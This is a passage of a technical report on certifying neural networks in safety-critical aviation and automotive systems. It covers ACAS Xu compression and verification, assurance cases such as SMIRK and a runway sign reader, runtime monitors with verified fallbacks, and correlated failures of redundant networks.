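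These proofs cover less than their descriptions suggest. The proof of the formal head-on requirement is correct, but it guarantees a turn only when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn started at that moment would move the aircraft about 20 feet sideways, far too little to prevent a near mid-air collision, which researchers count as anything closer than 500 feet.

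### Collisions in the closed loop

An engineer has to follow a whole encounter to find out whether the networks keep aircraft apart, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next input and possibly the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

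The researchers worked backwards from collisions, using a program that divided all the ways the aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have issued the required advisory. It repeated this until no earlier position remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. An unbroken chain of positions out to that distance is an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.

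The program rounded positions, speeds and headings before running a network, to keep the number of cases finite. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each suspected collision without rounding. They had a confirmed collision within a minute. In that encounter, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as the intruder came within range but still couldn't get out of its way. In another, the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

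A system that behaves like this could still satisfy all the proved requirements. Each requirement covers one advisory in one region of the input space, and none covers the outcome of a sequence of advisories. Proving more requirements of the same kind wouldn't help unless someone also proved that together they keep the aircraft apart. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, offers a way to connect requirements on individual actions to safety over time. An engineer first proves from the physics that a controller stays safe for as long as it runs if it picks only from a certain set of actions, then verifies that the network picks only from that set.

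Bak and Tran also proved, with a program that ran for 32 minutes, that the system with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks, although a developer could build the rounding into the product. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that one. Bak and Tran ran simulations of 1.5 million encounters each, the number an earlier evaluation of the system used. They found an average of 17 collisions per run when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only about one collision in every 14 runs when the height difference was changing. In 150 million encounters with a changing height difference, the aircraft never collided at more than 343 feet per second.

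Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the table, so compression may not have caused all these collisions. The table might also fail to protect a slow aircraft from a fast intruder, and they suggest that a longer range could fix this. Another collision looks more like a fault of the networks. Just before it, the intruder's bearing crossed the line directly behind the aircraft, where its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advice switched from weak left to strong right.

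### Storing the exceptions

A developer can guarantee that the compressed system agrees with the table by keeping the parts of the table that the networks get wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, call this store a safety net. Their design works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table's grid.
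2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. Use a verifier to check whether the network could give any other advisory somewhere in the box.
4. If it could, or if the verifier cannot tell, store the box with the table's entries.
5. In flight, look for the current situation among the stored boxes first. Use the table's answer if it is there, and run the network if it is not.

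The method was tested with both aircraft at the same height and flying at fixed speeds, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast, incomplete verifier went through them all in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then took two to three days on the boxes it had left undecided. Letting the speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million, and give each box five dimensions instead of three.

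Their two best designs agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of situations. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 95 per cent of the table's entries at distances above 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", so a network that never advised a turn would score about 95 per cent there. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the original 45 networks and found that they matched the table on 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that need no action, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that need a turn. Some of the mismatch may arise because Julian and colleagues trained the networks on an early prototype of the tables.

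The published sizes for this design are inconsistent. Damour and colleagues say the original networks take up 150 megabytes, but Pagetti (2023), one of the co-authors, later gave a figure of 3 megabytes in a talk, and that figure fits the networks' dimensions. For the restricted problem, the stored exceptions take up less than 200 kilobytes in the two best designs, whichever published figures are used. Boniol and colleagues cite a later doctoral thesis in which the system with its exceptions needs about 65 megabytes with one input held fixed. The exceptions therefore seem to need much more space as the problem gets closer to the real one.

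### The DLR study

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German aerospace centre, tested which networks give the smallest system overall. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS advises turns and fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while VCAS advises climbs and descents.

Each network was trained and tested on the same complete table. Reusing the training data would normally invalidate the test, but here the network only has to memorise a finite list, so there are no new cases to test. After training, a program ran the network on every entry and stored those the network got wrong.

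Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units did best. ReLU units, which the earlier studies had also used, gave fewer errors than two newer kinds of unit. Training the networks to pick the right advisory worked better than training them to reproduce all the scores, although Damour and colleagues had found the opposite with different architectures.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
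| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Agreement before adding exceptions | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per advisory | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

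Christensen and colleagues report that the system shrinks by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they measure this against the 4 gibibytes that the real ACAS Xu table needs. The tables they compressed are far smaller. Because their system returns only an advisory, the last row of the table shows the space needed to store those advisories directly, in grid order. For both HCAS and VCAS, this plain table is smaller than the network with its exceptions.

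Much of the excess arises because their program uses 210 to 280 bytes to store each exception. They estimate that a compact format would cut VCAS to about 20 mebibytes, making it smaller than the one-byte table. They warn that a full-scale system would be considerably larger than their figures. Their experiment therefore shows that the method reproduces the table exactly, but does not yet show that it saves memory.

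### Agreement between grid points

A real aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, and the two studies handle this differently. Damour and colleagues' verifier covers every point inside a box, including those between grid points. If the corners of a box carry different advisories, however, the network may give any of them anywhere in the box. Christensen and colleagues check only the grid points, and in flight their system rounds to the nearest one and gives its advisory.

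Rounding makes the system's behaviour predictable everywhere, but the answer at the nearest point may not be right for the actual situation. HCAS has 41 bearings for a full circle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. An intruder 20,000 feet away can then be almost 1,600 feet to one side of its rounded position, about three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

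The sources also disagree about how the original system reads the table. Boniol and colleagues say it uses the nearest grid point, while Christensen and colleagues say it interpolates the scores between neighbouring points. These rules can give different advice in the same situation, so the table is a complete specification only together with a rule for reading it. An applicant who changes the rule has to justify the change.

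### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the same tables without training a model. They wrote the six quantities that define a situation within each table as 30 binary digits and built a binary decision diagram. This is a decision tree that tests one digit at each step, with identical branches merged. Large neighbouring regions of the table carry the same advisory, so most branches merge. Each 944-megabyte table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and all five together take about 12 megabytes.

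The diagram gives the table's advisory at every grid point, which the researchers confirmed by running the generated program on every entry. On a desktop computer, the program took an average of 0.45 microseconds per advisory, compared with 1.6 microseconds for the networks. The diagram also makes requirements easy to check. A program builds a second diagram of the situations a requirement covers and checks whether the first diagram gives a wrong advisory in any of them.

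The analysable model, the diagrams, does better in this comparison. The original networks are smaller, but they get many of the turns wrong, and correcting them takes more space than the diagrams need. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation: the diagrams discard the scores, which ACAS Xu combines across intruders to choose an advisory when several approach at once. Adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. The DLR networks have the same limitation because they were trained only on the advisories. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists the table's focus on a single intruder as one of the drawbacks of ACAS Xu itself. A network trained on the scores could still be useful for encounters with several intruders, but the safety nets in both studies guarantee only the choice of advisory.

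### The argument for an assessor

Damour and colleagues built an assurance case with about 120 elements, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. They took the table as the required behaviour, then argued that the developers had found every situation in which the network departs from it and that the stored entries deal with each one. They also compared the two designs in simulated encounters, in case agreement with a standardised table was not enough to show that the system conforms.

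In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into patterns for the aviation standard that EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE were drafting. They stress that this was their own reading of an unfinished text. Christensen and colleagues map the design to EASA's guidance instead. The table below lists the main steps of these arguments and the assumption each depends on.

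| What the draft objectives ask for | Evidence from the safety net | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified limit on errors outside the training examples | No errors at any grid point once the exceptions are stored | Rounding to the grid is safe |
| Verification of the trained network against its requirements | Comparison with every table entry | The table states the right requirements |
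| The same verification for the network as installed | The same comparison | The flight computer's arithmetic gives the same advisories |
| Mitigation of situations the network handles badly | The system consults the store before the network | The lookup software is correct, which ordinary software standards can address |

The first row avoids the loose statistical bounds that are a problem for other deep networks, because the developer has checked the entire list. The third row needs more care than Christensen and colleagues give it. They ran the comparison on a workstation, but rounding can change a network's output, so a developer would have to repeat it on the flight computer.

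Under this argument, even a very poor network is acceptable, because the store corrects the network's errors. A better network only reduces the memory the system needs. All the evidence for safety comes from the table, which the network compresses.

The argument does not show that the table is right, and a perfect copy would reproduce any fault in it. Boniol and colleagues tested versions of Katz and colleagues' requirements on the tables themselves, and several did not hold. For example, if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the system should advise a strong right turn. The tables do this when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the only case that Katz and colleagues had checked. They do not always do it when the previous advisory was a right turn. Either the requirement is too strict or the table contains a fault, and only someone who understands the flying can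 decide which.

The networks could be certified only by combining the two routes. Damour and colleagues chose models small enough for a verifier to handle, and used new practice, the store and the assurance case, to deal with the remaining errors. An applicant who used the decision diagram could rely on model choice alone, but the component would no longer be learned.

### Other functions with a table

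Damour and colleagues describe using neural networks to compress tables as an emerging trend in control and navigation systems. In principle, the approach suits any function whose correct outputs engineers can calculate in advance but cannot calculate or store on board. For example, engineers could fill a table by running a slow simulation on the ground, then train a small network to reproduce the table in flight.

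The function must also have few inputs, or the table becomes too large to check. If each input can take 100 values, a table with four inputs has 100 million entries, and one with eight has 10¹⁶.

The braking-distance estimator has only four inputs, but its developers have only recorded stops, which leave out some combinations, rather than a table to copy. They could fill the gaps with a physical simulation, but it would rely on the same physics they found unreliable. For the pedestrian detector, developers cannot even list all the inputs. An image of 10 by 10 pixels in pure black and white has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and no program can supply the right label for each.

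## Image recognition, where no complete specification exists

A pedestrian detector has no table of right answers like the one for ACAS Xu. Its developers have to combine partial evidence about the data, training, tests and the rest of the vehicle, and persuade an assessor that it is enough. They set out this reasoning in an assurance case, as Damour and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. Engineers have published attempts at such cases for a car's emergency brake, a system that reads airport signs, and cameras that help pilots land and spot other aircraft.

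### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of element in an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, justifies the claim.

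Suppose a carmaker claims that its detector finds pedestrians reliably enough in daylight, and its evidence is a test in which the detector missed 12 people out of 10,000. The argument linking the evidence to the claim must show that these 10,000 people resemble the ones the car will meet, that the labels are right, and that the car can tolerate a miss rate of 0.12 per cent. Writing out these steps lets an assessor challenge each one separately. For example, an assessor could accept the test result but still reject the claim because all 10,000 people were adults.

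For learned components, the best-known guide to building such a case comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with reusable patterns of argument. The process has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what operating conditions.
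2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into requirements on the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. **Data.** They write requirements for the data and produce three separate sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and test it on the second set.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on the third set, which has had no influence on training, or prove properties of it.
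6. **Deployment.** They install the model and check that the whole system meets its safety requirements.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with its own argument, and the complete process yields 34 documents, data sets and other items. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. AMLAS sets no general pass mark for either, so each developer must choose and defend one.

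### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages of AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians. The team came from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and several engineering firms. They believe theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not helped write it. They published the code, the data and the whole safety case, so anyone can check their reasoning.

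SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The system's radar tracks objects ahead. If one is less than four seconds from a collision, the system passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a freely available neural network with about 7.5 million weights, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. An out-of-distribution check then looks for objects unlike those in the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar objects less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that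 the object is not a pedestrian. If the object passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The simulator had eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The team varied speed, direction and distance to generate 616 scenarios for each figure and 20 for each shape. They trained the detector on three of the figures and kept three others for final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a firm that had not developed the model led this verification. It used 208,884 images, but these came from only 1,848 scenarios with people and 40 with shapes, so there were far fewer independent trials than images.

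| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

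The detector also had to locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

The last row of the table shows that SMIRK failed one of its requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met them all. The written requirement allows two or more misses in no more than 1 per cent of runs, but the test report applies a limit of 3 per cent. The complete system had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of runs. Without the check, the detector would have met this requirement easily but exceeded the limit on false detections.

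### From a hazard to a test result

The requirement on false detections shows how an assurance case links a danger to a number. At a workshop, the team identified "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged that it could kill, and that a driver would have no chance to counteract it. From there the case proceeds in steps:

1. The system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
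2. The "only if" means that the pedestrian recognition component must reject objects that do not resemble its training data.
3. False detections must therefore not exceed 0.1 per cent of images within 80 metres.
4. The detector alone made 330 false detections in 158,066 images, or 0.21 per cent, which is too many.
5. With the check, 23 remained, or 0.015 per cent. All of these were real people whom the detector had boxed inaccurately, so braking for them would have been right.
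6. In 26 simulated drives towards a shape, the complete system never braked.

The third step is the weakest. Borg and colleagues adapted the limit from earlier research instead of deriving it from an acceptable rate of accidents. At ten images a second, a four-second approach to a harmless object produces about 40 images, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would allow a false detection in up to one approach in 25. The case contains no explanation of why that would be acceptable.

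The tests also used only plain spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, although the team was worried about braking for animals and traffic cones. The 26 drives would be too few in any case, because even if they were a random sample, their results would be compatible with a failure rate of 11 per cent.

For the opposite hazard, a missed pedestrian, the team chose 25 of 2,430 possible scenarios so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The test still counted as a pass because it only required the system to start braking.

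Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated world contains only what the team put there, so the detector's training included few objects to ignore. The detector found only 84 per cent of people who were partly outside the picture, and the check reduced this to 78 per cent. The check could not distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the system switches it off within 10 metres. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature. The team also had to remove most of the information about which firm had done what, because the firms feared liability. An assessor of a real product would want that information to confirm that the people who verified the model had not built it.

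### A sign reader at level C

A group at the Technical University of Munich tried to satisfy the existing aviation standard, DO-178C, without waiting for a new one. Their system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to find and read airport signs. If the system only informs the pilots, a failure has minor effects and level D is enough. If the system also warns them or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, it needs level C. A version that steered the aircraft would need level B or A.

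*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) deals with level D by moving training ahead of software development. The developer trains the network first, then gives the finished model to the programmers as their low-level requirements, the detailed design from which they write code. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything, and tests need only cover the written higher-level requirements.

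*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) examines 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It leaves out objectives for writing source code, and those for planning, configuration management and quality assurance, which machine learning hardly affects.

| How they handled the objectives | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly, sometimes in a new sense | 14 | To show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, they tested the networks on labelled images |
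| Met for the model but not for the installed program | 4 | Instead of testing the executable code against the low-level requirements, they tested the model |
| Justified by the system's architecture | 5 | They did not trace the weights to requirements or measure how much of the code the tests covered |

(Only four objectives in their detailed list rely on the architecture. The fifth seems to be an analysis of how parts of the code exchange data and control each other, which they say ordinary methods could provide but which they did not carry out.)

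The largest reinterpretation is to treat the image data as high-level requirements, so the images need the same reviews and records as written requirements. The written requirements specify three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. The developers tagged each image with the conditions it shows, and a program linked the tags to the requirements. A reviewer can then pick any requirement and see the images that represent it.

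The published example shows why this is useful. It lists 552 images by time of day but only 480 by weather, so 72 appear to have no weather tag. Only 48 show snow, and a perfect score on those would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 6 per cent. The requirements also cover each condition separately, but the conditions can combine in 1,296 ways, so at least 744 combinations have no image.

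Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks to justify the objectives they could not meet. One is a YOLOv2 network with a 19-layer core, written in MATLAB and trained on images from one flight simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN network with a 50-layer core, written in Python by different people and trained on images from another simulator. A comparator outputs the YOLOv2 result only if both networks detect the same sign in roughly the same place. The area shared by the two networks' bounding boxes must be at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. This test is lenient, since two equal boxes still pass, with a score of 0.33, when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The researchers chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, and did not calculate how large a disagreement would be dangerous.

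The architecture also explains why the argument applies only up to level C. Under ARP4754A, the aviation guidelines for system development, two independent parts that back each other up can each be one level below the function they share. Two level D networks can therefore support a level C function. A level B function would need two level C networks, or one at level B. A network at either level would have to meet the tracing and coverage objectives by itself, and the second network was included to avoid having to meet them.

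The argument depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, but Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often this happens. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says developers still need guidance on justifying such architectures. The tests on single networks are also limited. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' slides, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, report 99 per cent precision for the level D system on a test set in which a fifth of the images were real. The 2023 study reports an average precision of 100 per cent for the newer network on simulated images, but gives no rate of missed signs for either network.

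Level C also limits how often the function may fail, and the sign reader's case contains no failure rate to compare with that limit. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* sets a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches for another level C component, a network that finds the runway during landing. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. The developers also made the task easier by including every runway the system would meet in service in the training data, which they call healthy overfitting. They make no claim about unfamiliar runways, so an assessor has a finite list of places to ask about.

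### The EASA–Daedalean studies

SMIRK and the sign reader came from research groups with no product to sell. Daedalean, a Swiss company, wanted to sell neural networks to aircraft makers. Between 2019 and 2021, it carried out two ten-month studies of the problem with EASA, the regulator that would have to judge the networks. One study used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example, and the other used a system that spots nearby aircraft.

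Their main product was a W-shaped development process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and verification coming up the right. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the W adds a second dip for learning. Developers gather data to match the requirements, choose how to train and select models, train them, and evaluate the selected model on a test set. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Finally, someone independent checks that the developers used the data correctly throughout.

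The second verification is needed because the conversion can change the network's outputs. The first study mostly set this problem aside, but the second covered it, along with how to explain a network's output, detect unfamiliar inputs, and combine a network with conventional tracking software.

Cima and colleagues state that the two projects have investigated every step of the process, but this is weaker than showing that a product can pass every step. The process relies on generalisation guarantees, which EASA's later MLEAP project found inconclusive for deep networks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), EASA's page about the study, reports that an analysis of graphics processors, which remained confidential until 2024, also identified challenges in meeting the agency's rules for airborne electronics.

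Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn from these studies. The public version of the first contains 104 of its 135 pages, so readers cannot examine the whole argument, which they can do with SMIRK. The partners' accounts of the outcome also differ. The press release in AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) refers to opening the door to certification, while the report's disclaimer warns readers not to expect any future approval based on it.

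The FAA then sponsored a year-long project to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's own rules. Daedalean reports that the project included test flights of the landing system, which makes it the closest of these attempts to real use. But Daedalean also carried out the research and wrote the report (Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues) under contract to the FAA.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

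All these cases are meant to show that something is acceptable. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized this approach in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She preferred methods that start from the hazards and try to show how the system could be unsafe.

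Her critique had a recent example in the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and the consultancy QinetiQ had reviewed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, which was that fuel could reach a very hot air duct. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and said this assumption had turned the safety case into paperwork.

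Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Other supporters of the method have proposed recording doubts in the case itself. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, engineers list possible objections, known as defeaters, beside the claims they could undermine. The case is not finished until someone has answered each objection or accepted the remaining risk.

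SMIRK's published results show what this could add. SMIRK relies on the out-of-distribution check to prevent ghost braking, so an obvious defeater is that the check also rejects real people. On the verification images, the check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to stop. Of these, 2,546 involved the construction worker. None of the three figures in the training images was a construction worker, so the check may have treated his clothes as an anomaly.

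These misses matter more than their share of the images suggests, because once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The car braked in all four of the main system tests that featured the construction worker, so the fault doesn't appear every time. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and do not discuss the construction worker. Developers of a real car would have to retrain the check or narrow the claim.

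Independent review is the other common reply to Leveson. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine each case for gaps and authenticate the evidence. The Nimrod had an independent reviewer, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised it for approving work it had not examined properly. A reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and a reason to look for faults. Publishing everything, as the SMIRK team did, at least lets people with no stake in the result examine it.

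### Whether assurance cases improve safety

Leveson also complained that most writing on safety cases offered opinions or instructions, with little data on whether safety cases work. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill looked for such evidence by reviewing more than 50 sources and interviewing practitioners. They collected arguments for and against seven claimed benefits. Most of the support came from professional experience, not from comparisons of accident rates, which are difficult to make because serious accidents are rare and because an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes other practices at the same time.

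The vision cases cannot fill this gap. No authority approved any of these systems on the basis of the published case, so nobody knows which arguments an assessor would have rejected. SMIRK has no accident record because it has never controlled a real car, and its creators insist that it never should. Most of these teams were also testing methods they had devised or hoped to see accepted. Dmitriev and colleagues assessed their own workflow, and Daedalean helped write the process it later tested for the FAA. Borg and colleagues did not design AMLAS, but they invited its developers to give them a workshop. The only outside review they report for their safety case is the journal's peer review.

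The cases are better evidence of how much work the approach takes. SMIRK uses one camera and one radar and handles only a single pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, yet its team spent two years on the project and produced 185 gigabytes of images along with the 34 items that AMLAS requires. Rain, darkness or a second pedestrian would each require new data, new tests and a new argument that the old results still hold.

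## Trials of monitors and fallback systems

The teams behind SMIRK and the sign reader tried to collect enough evidence about their networks to satisfy an assessor. A developer can instead leave the network uncertified, or certify it at a low level, and rely on conventional parts around it to keep the system safe whatever the network does. Engineers can specify, trace and test those parts in the usual way. The safety nets for ACAS Xu use a similar idea, but their designers could list every error in advance. For most learned components, a monitor has to catch errors as they happen.

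### The Simplex arrangement

Seto and colleagues described the basic design in 1998 and called it Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned component, runs the system most of the time. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a switch can hand control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified.

The switch to the fallback must happen while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can keep it safe from then on. Let $R$ be the set of these states. At each check, the monitor computes every state the system could reach by the next check, whatever the learned controller does. If all of those states are in $R$, the learned controller stays in charge. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, and it will succeed because the previous check guaranteed that the present state is in $R$. This guarantee doesn't depend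 on how the learned controller behaves, so it holds for any network.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a barrier whose position is on a map, and the fallback is full braking. On a wet road the car needs 58 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car can travel another 8 metres before it starts to slow down, so the monitor must switch to the fallback about 66 metres from the barrier. On a dry road it could wait until the car is 37 metres away. A monitor that cannot detect whether the road is wet has to use 66 metres on every road, and will sometimes interrupt a network that was about to brake normally.

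Some designs correct the learned controller's commands instead of replacing it. An active set invariance filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the system within its safe states. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) apply an assurance argument to a neural-network controller with such a filter, under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

Aviation's standard for this arrangement is ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft the second edition, explain it in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all have the assurance level that the function requires. For example, if a learned autopilot performs a level A function, those three parts need level A assurance, but the autopilot can remain unassured. The developer must also provide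 a working monitor and a working fallback throughout the operating range, or prohibit operation wherever either is missing.

One aim of the standard is to let developers upgrade the unassured function with few changes to the certification. That would be a large benefit for a learned component, since retraining otherwise invalidates much of the earlier evidence. But the standard does not settle how much evidence the network itself still needs. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), leaves open how to determine and adjust a learned component's criticality.

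### Multiplying two failure rates

The case for a monitor usually rests on a multiplication. Suppose that a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. The rate of undetected errors is then

$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} = \lambda_{\text{error}} \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{component errs}) = 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

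The second factor in the formula must be the monitor's miss rate on the component's actual errors, not on substitutes such as images with artificial noise. If the same fog hides pedestrians from both the detector and a camera-based monitor, both fail on the same inputs, and the result can approach 10⁻³ per hour, the rate without a monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the same warning about multiplying two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ to claim 10⁻⁸.

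To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 real errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the component makes one error every 1,000 hours, collecting that many takes about three million hours of operation. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the whole system directly would take just as long, so adding a monitor saves no testing by itself. Engineers can collect errors faster by replaying recordings or using a deliberately bad network, but they then have to show that these errors resemble those of the finished component.

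A very simple monitor can avoid this problem. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that an assessor can put an upper limit on the average rate of undetected errors by multiplying the component's failure probability by the probability that the monitor contains any fault at all. The calculation assumes that a faulty monitor misses every error and a faultless one misses none. If the assessor puts the probability of a fault in the monitor at 10⁻³, the undetected rate averages no more than 10⁻⁶ per hour, provided that the doubts about the component and the monitor are unrelated. This is a strong reason to build monitors from ordinary code or analysable models, which can plausibly be faultless.

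### Redundant networks

Developers often propose checking one network with another, as in the sign reader. The same idea failed a well-known test with conventional programs, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986. Working separately from the same specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. On a million test inputs, most versions were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently.

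Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the year before why programs that different people write separately can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. If $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$, then the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The product of two networks' failure rates is only the first term in the probability that both fail together. For example, suppose that one image in 100 is difficult, and that each network misses the pedestrian in a tenth of the difficult images and in none of the others. Each network then has a miss rate of 10⁻³. Both miss the same pedestrian in one image in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their miss rates, even though neither network influences the other.

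Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers made errors on the same images far more often than chance would explain, whatever their architecture. Changing how networks are trained reduces this overlap more than changing their architecture. Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found in 2021 that the more two networks differed in their training methods and data, the less correlated their errors were. The sign reader's designers were therefore right to use images from two different simulators.

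### Taxiing with a monitored network

The best-documented trials concern TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer network that estimates, from a camera image, the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

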